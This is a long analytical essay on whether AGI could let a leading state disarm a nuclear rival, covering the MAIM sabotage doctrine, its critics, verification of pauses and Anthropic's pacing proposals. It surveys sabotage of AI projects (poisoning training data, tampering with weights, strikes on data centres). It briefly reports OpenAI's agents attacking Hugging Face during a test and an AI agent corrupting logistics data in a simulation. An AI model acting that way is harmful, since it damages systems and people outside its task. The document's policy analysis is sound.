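Pimpale recognizes that the leader faces a dilemma over whether to prepare secretly or openly. Secrecy gives the rival less chance to respond but brings no benefit until the leader strikes, and espionage could expose the plan. If the leader prepares openly, the rival might give in without a war, but it might also disperse its forces and look for countermeasures. Pimpale thinks the leader's better AI would let it answer those countermeasures faster than the rival could invent new ones. That seems plausible for software but much less so for tunnels, decoys and extra patrols, which the rival can have in place before the leader has built anything to defeat them.

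Skeptics can always reply that a superintelligence would find some method nobody has thought of. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. A defender could disconnect command networks that AGI can hack. Fearon has no answer if AGI can then brainwash the officers, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be anyone's main worry by then. He suggests asking what even a superintelligence could not do. For instance, it could not break the laws of physics or predict an order that a general had chosen by tossing a coin in private. These limits are real but loose, and they don't rule out a better way of finding submarines. Goldstein and Salib call assuming godlike AI the second most common mistake in the debate, after underrating how much AI could change.

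### What a disarmed rival could still do

Even if the leader could destroy or block all of the rival's nuclear weapons, R(t), the damage the rival could inflict in reply, would not fall to zero. North Korea could heavily bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, and Chinese missiles could hit American bases in the western Pacific. The rival could also attack power grids and banks through their computers, seize ships and property, or stop exporting minerals and medicines that the leader's economy needs. Some of this damage would come slowly, and a government willing to fight a nuclear war might accept it. But an estimate of the interval that counted only warheads would be too long.

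The rival might also have allies. Before striking the United States, China would have to take account of British and French submarines, because the NATO treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Pimpale thinks Britain and France might not respond, but China could not be sure that they would stay out.

Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme option for a desperate government. It could hide a nuclear stockpile on its own territory and threaten to detonate it all at once, causing a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be useless because the government would not need to deliver any warheads. But it would also be threatening its own people, so the leading state might not believe it.

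The threat of nuclear retaliation is less useful for protecting a country's lesser interests than its vital ones. Goldstein and Salib think that an American arsenal would still deter a China with AGI from invading the United States, but could not credibly deter it from expanding in the South China Sea. A leader might therefore win proxy wars or take marginal territory while its rival kept every warhead. The strict interval would be zero, since the rival could still inflict unacceptable damage. But the leader would have considerable freedom to act, because the rival would not think the matter worth a nuclear war. Fearon agrees that early users of AGI might gain some territory this way, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. In the long run, he expects AI to help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire.

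A frightened state can most easily keep the interval closed by putting its missiles on higher alert, launching on warning, or giving more officers the authority to fire, but these measures are dangerous. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis on the Bulgarian news site Fakti, says that states worried about AI attacks on their command systems may want fewer steps between an attack and the response. That leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for an American missile launch. Horowitz (2026) sees a similar pattern in AI adoption: the more confident states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

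A technically sound second strike may therefore fail to keep the peace if its owner doesn't trust it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume with Fearon's chapter, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Even if a disarming strike were impossible, a government that thought its rival would soon be capable of one could still attack first.

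## The case that rivals would sabotage a leader before the interval opens

A government that expected a rival's AI to disarm it could attack the AI project rather than the rival's missiles. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predict that great powers would do this. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to obtain superintelligence for itself alone can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, so it has a reason not to try.

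The rival would start with the least visible methods and go further if they failed:

- espionage, to find out what the project is doing and where;
- covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), so that the finished system disappoints;
- open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants;
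- missile strikes or other physical attacks on data centres;
- wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Developers can't predict the results of a training run very well even when nobody interferes, which would help to hide a cyberattack.

Successful sabotage would prevent the monopolist interval. Nuclear retaliation deters a leader that already has some means of attack, whereas sabotage would stop the leader from building those means, so the rival would never lose its ability to retaliate. If the threat of sabotage were enough to deter the leader, the rival would not have to carry it out.

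MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published that September, say that MAD depends on retaliation while MAIM depends on pre-emption. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas anyone who sabotaged an American or Chinese AI project would be attacking a nuclear power.

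### The monopoly strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals in many ways, but the rivals' nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the winner's mercy. Such a monopoly is close to what Tan means by an endless interval.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the pursuit of such a monopoly, which they call the "monopoly strategy". Their example is a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, has suggested. They imagine the government sending AI chips and top researchers to a compound in the American desert. The compound would be easy to spot by satellite and within reach of missiles. China would have reason to stop the project because the United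 States might succeed and dominate China, or might lose control of its AI. They therefore think that such a project would typically end in extreme escalation.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this too pessimistic, because China would have to be convinced enough about superintelligence to risk a war over it. He notes that states have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when doing so would have made strategic sense. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent the American deliberations about attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States decided not to attack.

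Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current defence would protect a leader's above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground data centre would be difficult to cool and even harder to expand, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Rivals would also have years to sabotage the construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to shield their data centres from attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also propose putting large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

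### What the rival would have to weigh

The follower has to notice the danger in time and believe it is serious enough to justify the risk of war. It also has to be able to do enough damage and to keep the conflict from becoming nuclear.

Suppose a government considers domination by its rival exactly as bad as nuclear war. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival's project will lead to domination, and a 50 per cent chance that sabotage would stop the project. Sabotage would then reduce the chance of domination by 25 percentage points, so it is worth doing only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than that. Both estimates would change as the project advanced, and the invented figures below illustrate how.

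| When the follower acts | Chance that the project leads to domination | Chance that sabotage stops it | Highest added risk of nuclear war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Midway | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The case for sabotage is strongest somewhere in the middle of the leader's work. Early on, the follower isn't sure there is anything to stop, and by the time it is sure, the leader may have finished most of the work or have better defences. If AI improves very quickly, the middle period could be short.

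### Seeing the danger in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side could watch the other well enough. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.) Chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest things to count, but a better algorithm might matter just as much and be invisible from a satellite. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for much less than comparable American models cost, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

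Arnold sees three further problems. A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency could detect and interpret it. The work is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, with more in Europe, and Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. Spying to measure a rival's progress also looks the same as spying to steal its methods, so the monitoring could make the conflict worse.

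A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, or they might miss a new design and do nothing. Each side would also have a reason to attack first, because it would know that the other might attack on poor evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict. They reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and that inspections and agreed warning steps would reduce them. This is a fair defence of the policy, but it gives less support to the prediction that rivals would stop a leader in time, because a rival that fails to see the danger will not act.

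Good intelligence may not be enough either. Delaney expects China to be able to follow technical work inside American projects because those projects have weak security. But he reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. A government with that view could understand the leader's project accurately and still not see it as a threat.

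### Where the line would be

In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international moratorium on advanced AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, cites his proposal and then examines what action would trigger an attack under MAIM. It sets seven conditions for deterrence, and the first three concern this red line. The leader must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see the leader cross it, and both must know where it is.

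Hendrycks favours drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would do a decade of development in a year.

MIRI first objects that this line comes too late. If recursion moved quickly, the leader might soon get from automated research to a weapon, such as malware that could disable a nuclear arsenal. The leader could also approach the line in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack. Companies already use AI in their research and will use it more each year. A model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too, and developers can improve it further after training in ways they do not fully foresee.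 A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this progress from a distance.

The plan is also circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, a rival may be unable to tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks the rival could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as ordinary AI services or targets unrelated to AI, and governments have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

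Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the argument about speed to David Abecassis. They answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. If it were faster, states could use inspections to enforce earlier red lines. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. Courts apply words like "reasonable" without defining them exactly, and a leader could learn from small acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

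Vagueness can deter, but a court decides what was reasonable after the event, with evidence from both sides, while a government would have to decide in advance and mostly in secret. The argument about timing is stronger, though it depends on a forecast that nobody has been able to test. MIRI would avoid relying on that forecast by drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, both of which other countries can see. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, at least for a time.

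### How much damage is enough

Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. MIRI notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of tabletop exercises described by MIRI, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. Mowshowitz thinks a well-resourced effort might delay a project by months, but he isn't sure even of that.

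A few months may still be enough to remove the lead. In the absence of other effects,

new lead = old lead + delay to the follower − delay to the leader

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said in July 2026 that China was three to five months behind the United States, according to Defense One (2026). If he is right, a six-month delay to the American projects would put China one to three months ahead. The United States would then be the follower, with the same reason to sabotage China. Both countries would have to slow down for the sabotage to end there, and Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to slow down.

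A follower could also shorten the gap by stealing the leader's model weights. In a comment on a critical article, a defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such theft is a kind of maiming attack, because it reduces the leader's relative advantage. The theft would work best if the follower had enough chips to run the stolen model.

Whether delay would deter a leader is a separate question. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in March 2025, the same month as the original proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. If success is worth 100 and the rival has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project, an attempt is worth 10 on average, before subtracting the cost of building it, while giving up is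 worth nothing. Sabotage would make the attempt worse than giving up only if it also did at least 11 units of other damage, for instance to the power grid.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the most dangerous development methods, such as recursion, if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. They also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences once it understood how far its rivals would go. That last argument depends on damage beyond the AI project, which would require the riskier methods of attack on the list.

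### Would China take the risk?

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the follower. He gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
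- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. The first two claims alone give 42 per cent, which is more relevant to the interval because a six-month delay could remove a small lead even if Washington refused to back down. Delaney's numbers also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is the path most likely to lead to war.

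The numbers are one analyst's judgement, and the claims affect one another. As Delaney says, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. His second claim also requires an actual attack, so it would count as false if the threat of one deterred the United States from ever trying to pull ahead.

Delaney wrote this after Hendrycks and Khoja had replied to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier article he wrote with Wildeford. That article lists ways in which MAIM falls short of MAD. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation is nearly certain to do terrible damage, while sabotage might achieve little and its victim might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja say that comparing MAIM with MAD is the wrong test. Sabotage in their scheme is not a response to an attack, so they argue that the saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive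 one. Nor, in their view, does anyone need to identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project can deter a leader regardless of who might sabotage it.

Their answer does not solve the problem of escalation because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, the leader can threaten the saboteur in turn. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such American threats as proof that a vague threat can work, since no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But the MAIM list of methods includes attacks on power plants, so if the American threat deters those attacks, it also protects American AI projects.

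Missiles would be riskier. According to Delaney, China apparently has no long-range missile it could fire at the American mainland that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear, so a conventional strike on a data centre might look like the start of a nuclear war. Delaney suggests that China could begin with small attacks and leave time to negotiate, but small attacks are the least likely to stop a well-protected project.

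### Restraint in place of threats

Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers, later proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and disperse, hide and defend their data centres and other infrastructure to make them hard to destroy. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, and that MAIM reverses this logic by requiring both sides to stay ready to strike first.

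He instead expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Like Fearon, he expects discoveries to take time to become usable power. On this forecast, no single moment would give one state absolute power, so a monopolist interval would be unlikely to open and rivals would have little to prevent. He admits that leaders who believed otherwise might still attack.

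Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The second measure would do more to keep an interval from opening against the United States, because a follower could keep all its data centres and still lose its ability to retaliate.

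Both proposals came after the September 2025 reply, but Hendrycks and Khoja had already rejected relying on promises. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Rehman and colleagues had charged that threatening sabotage is coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They also think that a race between secretive, heavily protected projects would cause panic.

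The two sides disagree most sharply about protecting data centres. If progress will be gradual, as Mazarr argues, protection removes a temptation to attack and gives up little, but it would let the leader finish the recursion if Hendrycks is right that one could produce sudden dominance. They also differ on how much a rival would have to destroy. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues are thinking of a few enormous sites where the leading project trains its models. An attacker might be able to reach those, unless the leader had learned to spread training over many smaller sites.

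### Sabotage by the leader

The leader can use the same methods, and may be better at them. Delaney suggests that a state with a large enough AI lead could interfere with its rivals' AI development while it built up an economic and then a military advantage. Arnold likewise expects a dominant state to limit or eliminate its rival's AI programme. In the formula for the lead, delaying the follower lengthens the lead by as much as an equal delay to the leader shortens it. If a leader is five months ahead, delays its rival by six months and loses two months to its rival's sabotage, it ends up nine months ahead.

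The leader could then repeat the attack. If it set the follower back six months every six months, the follower would make no net progress, and a temporary lead would become permanent even if the leader's own AI stopped advancing. Repeated attacks would not open a monopolist interval by themselves, because a follower with no AI at all could still fire its nuclear missiles. But they would give the leader time to work on disarming the follower, and once an interval was open, the leader could attack the research and factories that the follower needed to recover.

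Mazarr describes the leader's advantage as a "veto", because a side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. A follower that understood this would want to act early, when its evidence was weakest.

A state that found hackers in its AI training system would struggle to tell whether they were trying to stop a bid for dominance or assist one. A leader could claim that it was only enforcing a balance, and might even believe it. MAIM assumes that both sides remain vulnerable, but a leader could protect its own data centres while attacking its rival's. It might not need to attack if it controlled the supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

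### Attack and defence when both sides have capable AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that AI often favours the attacker, but its argument is about engineered diseases and critical infrastructure. Power and water companies may run the same software for decades, sometimes because its maker has gone out of business, and AI could find the flaws before anyone fixed them. The paper also says that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. An AI company's own systems are more like Chrome, since the company can update them whenever it likes and could have its AI look for flaws. But its data centre's electricity may come from much older equipment.

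Mowshowitz expects sabotage to get harder because AI will do more of the work and check it for errors, leaving human insiders less chance to tamper with it unnoticed. He also expects companies that take the threat seriously to accept the cost of better defences. Missile attackers still seem to have the advantage over defenders, for the reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give. Better cyber defence could therefore push a determined rival towards physical attack, which carries a greater risk of nuclear war.

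*Red Kraken*, a simulation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, shows how an attacker might get round defences. An AI agent played China against an American side that was trying to defend a wide range of systems. The agent moved to undefended logistics software and corrupted the data the American side used to plan shipments. But the agent was targeting military supplies, and an AI developer guarding a few training sites would have less to defend.

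There is little public evidence beyond this. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, describe the precise capabilities and timing of AI-run cyberattacks as unknown. A useful test would have to have one AI system attack a real training run while another of similar ability defended it, and measure how many months the defender lost. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of the answer, but they have little reason to publish it.

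### What governments have said

Hendrycks and Khoja think security officials already understand the danger. They argue that spying on a rival's AI and preparing to disrupt it are part of these officials' ordinary work, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones. This is plausible, but it is an inference from what security agencies do. In public, American officials talk mostly about staying ahead.

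President Trump's AI Action Plan says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits (quoted in American Global Strategies, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of a duty to promote American technological leadership as well as protect it (reported by the Center for a New American Security, 2025). Neither statement treats a rival's lead as grounds for an attack. McCaul came closer to the worry behind MAIM. He said that Congress had heard how much destruction Anthropic's Mythos model could cause in the wrong hands, and that the American lead was not very long, but he did not propose sabotage.

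Mazarr concludes that neither government seems to think the way MAIM requires. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He writes that most reports of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A RAND exercise suggests this could change with a government's beliefs about AGI. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

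Governments are unlikely to announce a plan for covert sabotage, so their silence is weak evidence about whether they have one. It is stronger evidence against the claim that MAIM already deters anyone. Mowshowitz argues that for deterrence to work, each side has to know that the other takes superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it. China could secretly plan to disable an American project and succeed, but the plan could not discourage Washington from starting the project if Washington didn't know about it.

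## Whether a verified lead would bring caution or coercion

Reliable monitoring could restore the monopolist interval in Tan's first sense, in which the leader knows that its rival is years behind and can afford to wait. How long it needs to wait depends on how well safety research works. Tan writes the chance that the AGI is safe as

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which it makes progress. Take the earlier example, with a prize worth 2, a deployment cost of 1 and a catastrophe costing 10. Deploying breaks even once π rises from 0.8 to about 0.92. If getting to 0.8 took five years, getting to 0.92 would take about 2.7 more. If the catastrophe cost 100, π would have to reach 0.99, which would take another 9.4 years. A verified lead of three years would be enough in the first case and much too short in the second.

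The follower also cares about what happens after the wait, because the extra safety research makes a catastrophe less likely but leaves the follower's share of the prize close to zero. So a leader that uses the first kind of interval carefully is also preparing for the second kind, in which it could act with impunity.

### When the follower learns that time is short

Monitoring also lets the follower see how close the leader is to deploying AGI. Tan warns of "breakout" instability, in which a follower that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe AGI of its own in self-defence. He expects monitoring to calm most of the race but trigger a sprint at the end.

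His payoffs make the sprint less certain than he suggests. Suppose the leader's AGI has a 0.92 chance of being safe and the follower's has a 0.6 chance. If the prize is worth 2 and a catastrophe costs 10, the follower's expected loss is 3.8 if it deploys and 0.8 if it lets the leader go first, so it should wait. But this calculation assumes that a follower who loses the race only misses out on the prize. If the follower also expected to lose its independence, and considered that loss about a third as bad as the catastrophe, it would do better to deploy. The danger of a breakout therefore depends on what the follower thinks the leader would do with a safe AGI.

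Tan proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies need an enforcer, and no authority stands above the states. A leader that had promised half the prize would have to hand it over just when nobody could force it to.

### What the rival is afraid of

Patell and Guest, who both work at AI policy research organisations, ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) how the United States could reassure its rivals in this position. They say foreign governments would most fear "trampling", an American attempt to use a decisive advantage to threaten their country's survival. They think it is far from clear that AI could provide such an advantage, but a government that believed it could might go to war to stop the United States from getting it.

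A private company's success could be enough to cause alarm. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The Chinese writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to trample its rival. Suppose Beijing gives the first a 50 per cent chance of being true, the second 50 per cent if the first is true, and the third 40 per cent if both are. It would then put its chance of being trampled at 10 per cent. An American promise that halved the third figure would reduce that to 5 per cent. But the monitoring that lets Tan's leader relax could also raise the second figure to 100 per cent, if inspections convinced Beijing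 that the United States was certainly on course. Beijing's estimate would then double to 20 per cent, and the same promise would only bring it back to 10.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises may not help much. First, power could shift, so a penalty that looks heavy today, such as a damaged reputation or a large fine, might mean little to a state that AI had made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions could change, because elections replace leaders and having great power may change the ones who stay.

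A leader cannot solve this problem by making sacrifices to signal restraint. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to a leader that intends to be restrained, and 80 to one that intends to attack later, because the second would also keep its chance of dominance. The second leader would then make any sacrifice that the first would make, and the rival could not tell them apart. A penalty imposed only if the leader attacks would separate them, provided it was larger than the gains from attacking.

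### Which promises the leader could take back

Patell and Guest suggest using several measures together because they expect each to be inadequate alone. A leader could undo or avoid most of them.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | How the leader could undo or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises to respect sovereignty | Breaking them would damage the leader's reputation | Break them once its reputation matters less |
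| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Their careers are evidence of their intentions | Replace them |
| Rules in the AI's specification against violating sovereignty | The AI should refuse to help with an attack | Rewrite the rules, or retrain the AI cheaply |
| Stronger congressional control over first strikes | A president would pay a political price for acting alone | Use covert action, or deny that the operation counts as war |
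| AI chips held in another country | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | Take them by force, or build enough chips at home |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | They would be useless for a first strike | Build other weapons |

The congressional measure shows how easily a new weapon could fall outside an old rule. US administrations argued that they did not need Congress's approval for air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A 2014 reform bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run first strike might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

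Holding chips abroad is more promising, because the leader could keep using them remotely while the host could destroy them. To escape the penalty, an attacking leader would have to strike its rival and secure the chips at the same moment. But the host would need to hold enough chips for their loss to matter, and Patell and Guest accept that no American government would agree to anything like this today.

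The promise may only have to last until the follower catches up. If the follower expects that to take five years, it needs reassurance only for those five. A leader who expects only a short advantage could offer this reassurance much more credibly than one whose advantage would never end.

### How long a mutual pause could hold

If both sides stopped improving their AI, neither would have to trust the other's distant intentions, but each would have to notice cheating in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much time they would have. In his model, a leader and a follower agree to pause while continuing their safety research, and the follower may secretly carry on. Three times matter:

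- the detection delay, from the start of the cheating until the leader discovers it;
- the implementation delay, from the discovery until the leader has restarted its own programme;
- the catch-up time, which the follower's secret programme needs to reach the level where the leader stopped.

The leader can respond while it is still ahead if

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

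It also stays ahead if the pause is due to end before the follower catches up.

The catch-up time can be longer than the lead. A follower makes some of its progress by copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If its own research runs at a constant speed,

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With a lead of six months and u at 3.9, about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying, and it needs 12 months to catch up. If half comes from copying, it needs 8.3 months, and if none does, it needs only six.

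Both sides would keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would run faster. In his main case, Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The last column below applies his condition to a leader that takes six months to detect cheating and one month to restart.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|
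| 0 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 | None: 1.3 months too late |

The gap in ability between the two sides is the same in every row. An inspection system good enough for the first year would fail in the third, even though neither side had visibly broken the agreement.

Gan then asks when both governments would pay for enough inspection to deter cheating. He gives each country 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from cheating without a response, and 1.0 from an open race. A country also gets 1.0 if the other side detects its cheating in time, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. Neither country will spend more on inspection than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys enough inspection only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, which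 it is until almost the nineteenth month. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last into the thirty-second month, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start.

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a follower that cheated anyway would have about a two in three chance of escaping detection. Gan also treats losing first place, even briefly, as a strategic defeat. In his main case, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final level of AI first. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it decisively before losing it, and a leader with missile submarines at sea would be hard to defeat in a few months.

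The model supports Tan on one point, that a bigger lead makes restraint easier. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the assumed price of inspection. But the leader can cheat too, and Gan's main case assumes the follower would then have 12 months to respond. If this time also shrank as the leader added chips, the agreement might last only about a year.

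Gan also considers a leader that pauses alone. In his scenario, a race at full speed carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause for safety research cuts it to 29 per cent. Those figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level, perhaps because it then intervenes against the other programme. If the follower also continues to the final level, the chance is 99 per cent without the pause and 94 per cent with it. Most of the benefit of the pause would therefore depend on the leader stopping the follower afterwards. A gentler option is for the leader to share what it had learned. If the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 94 per cent to 47 per cent.

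### Amodei's "extra year or two"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been asking for this kind of time since at least February 2025, when he said the United States should keep a two-year lead over China through export controls and use part of it to work on safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. He argued that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop both from pressing on.

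In September 2026 he went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and during a test OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He first wanted outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and coordination with China would come last. Meanwhile, the United States would restrict China's access to chips and protect its models from theft and copying.

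The heads of rival laboratories welcomed the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said that his company would admit evaluators too. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The companies proposed to use the lead for safety, while the government was talking about victory. A Chinese official would have good reason to give more weight to the government, because it would decide how to use the lead against China.

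China's *Global Times* did not read the essay as an offer of restraint either. Alberto quotes its charge that Amodei wanted to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The chip export controls in Amodei's plan give this charge some support, because they lengthen the American lead whatever Washington intends to do with it.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, similarly criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader pauses while the follower sprints. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear catastrophe more, but restricting its chips does not stop it. The article also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Satellites could count the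 missiles covered by the SALT treaties, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Such talks could make both governments take a shared catastrophe more seriously, and the channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But the leader would not learn from either one how far behind its rival was, and Tan's restored interval requires that knowledge.

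### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also imposed a 14-day wait before any new model that advanced the frontier could help develop later ones, except in safety work. Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on the essay, quotes him calling the six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

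By that estimate, Anthropic gave up between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead. The "extra year or two" would use up all of it unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. Anthropic could not give up the national lead on its own, because Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

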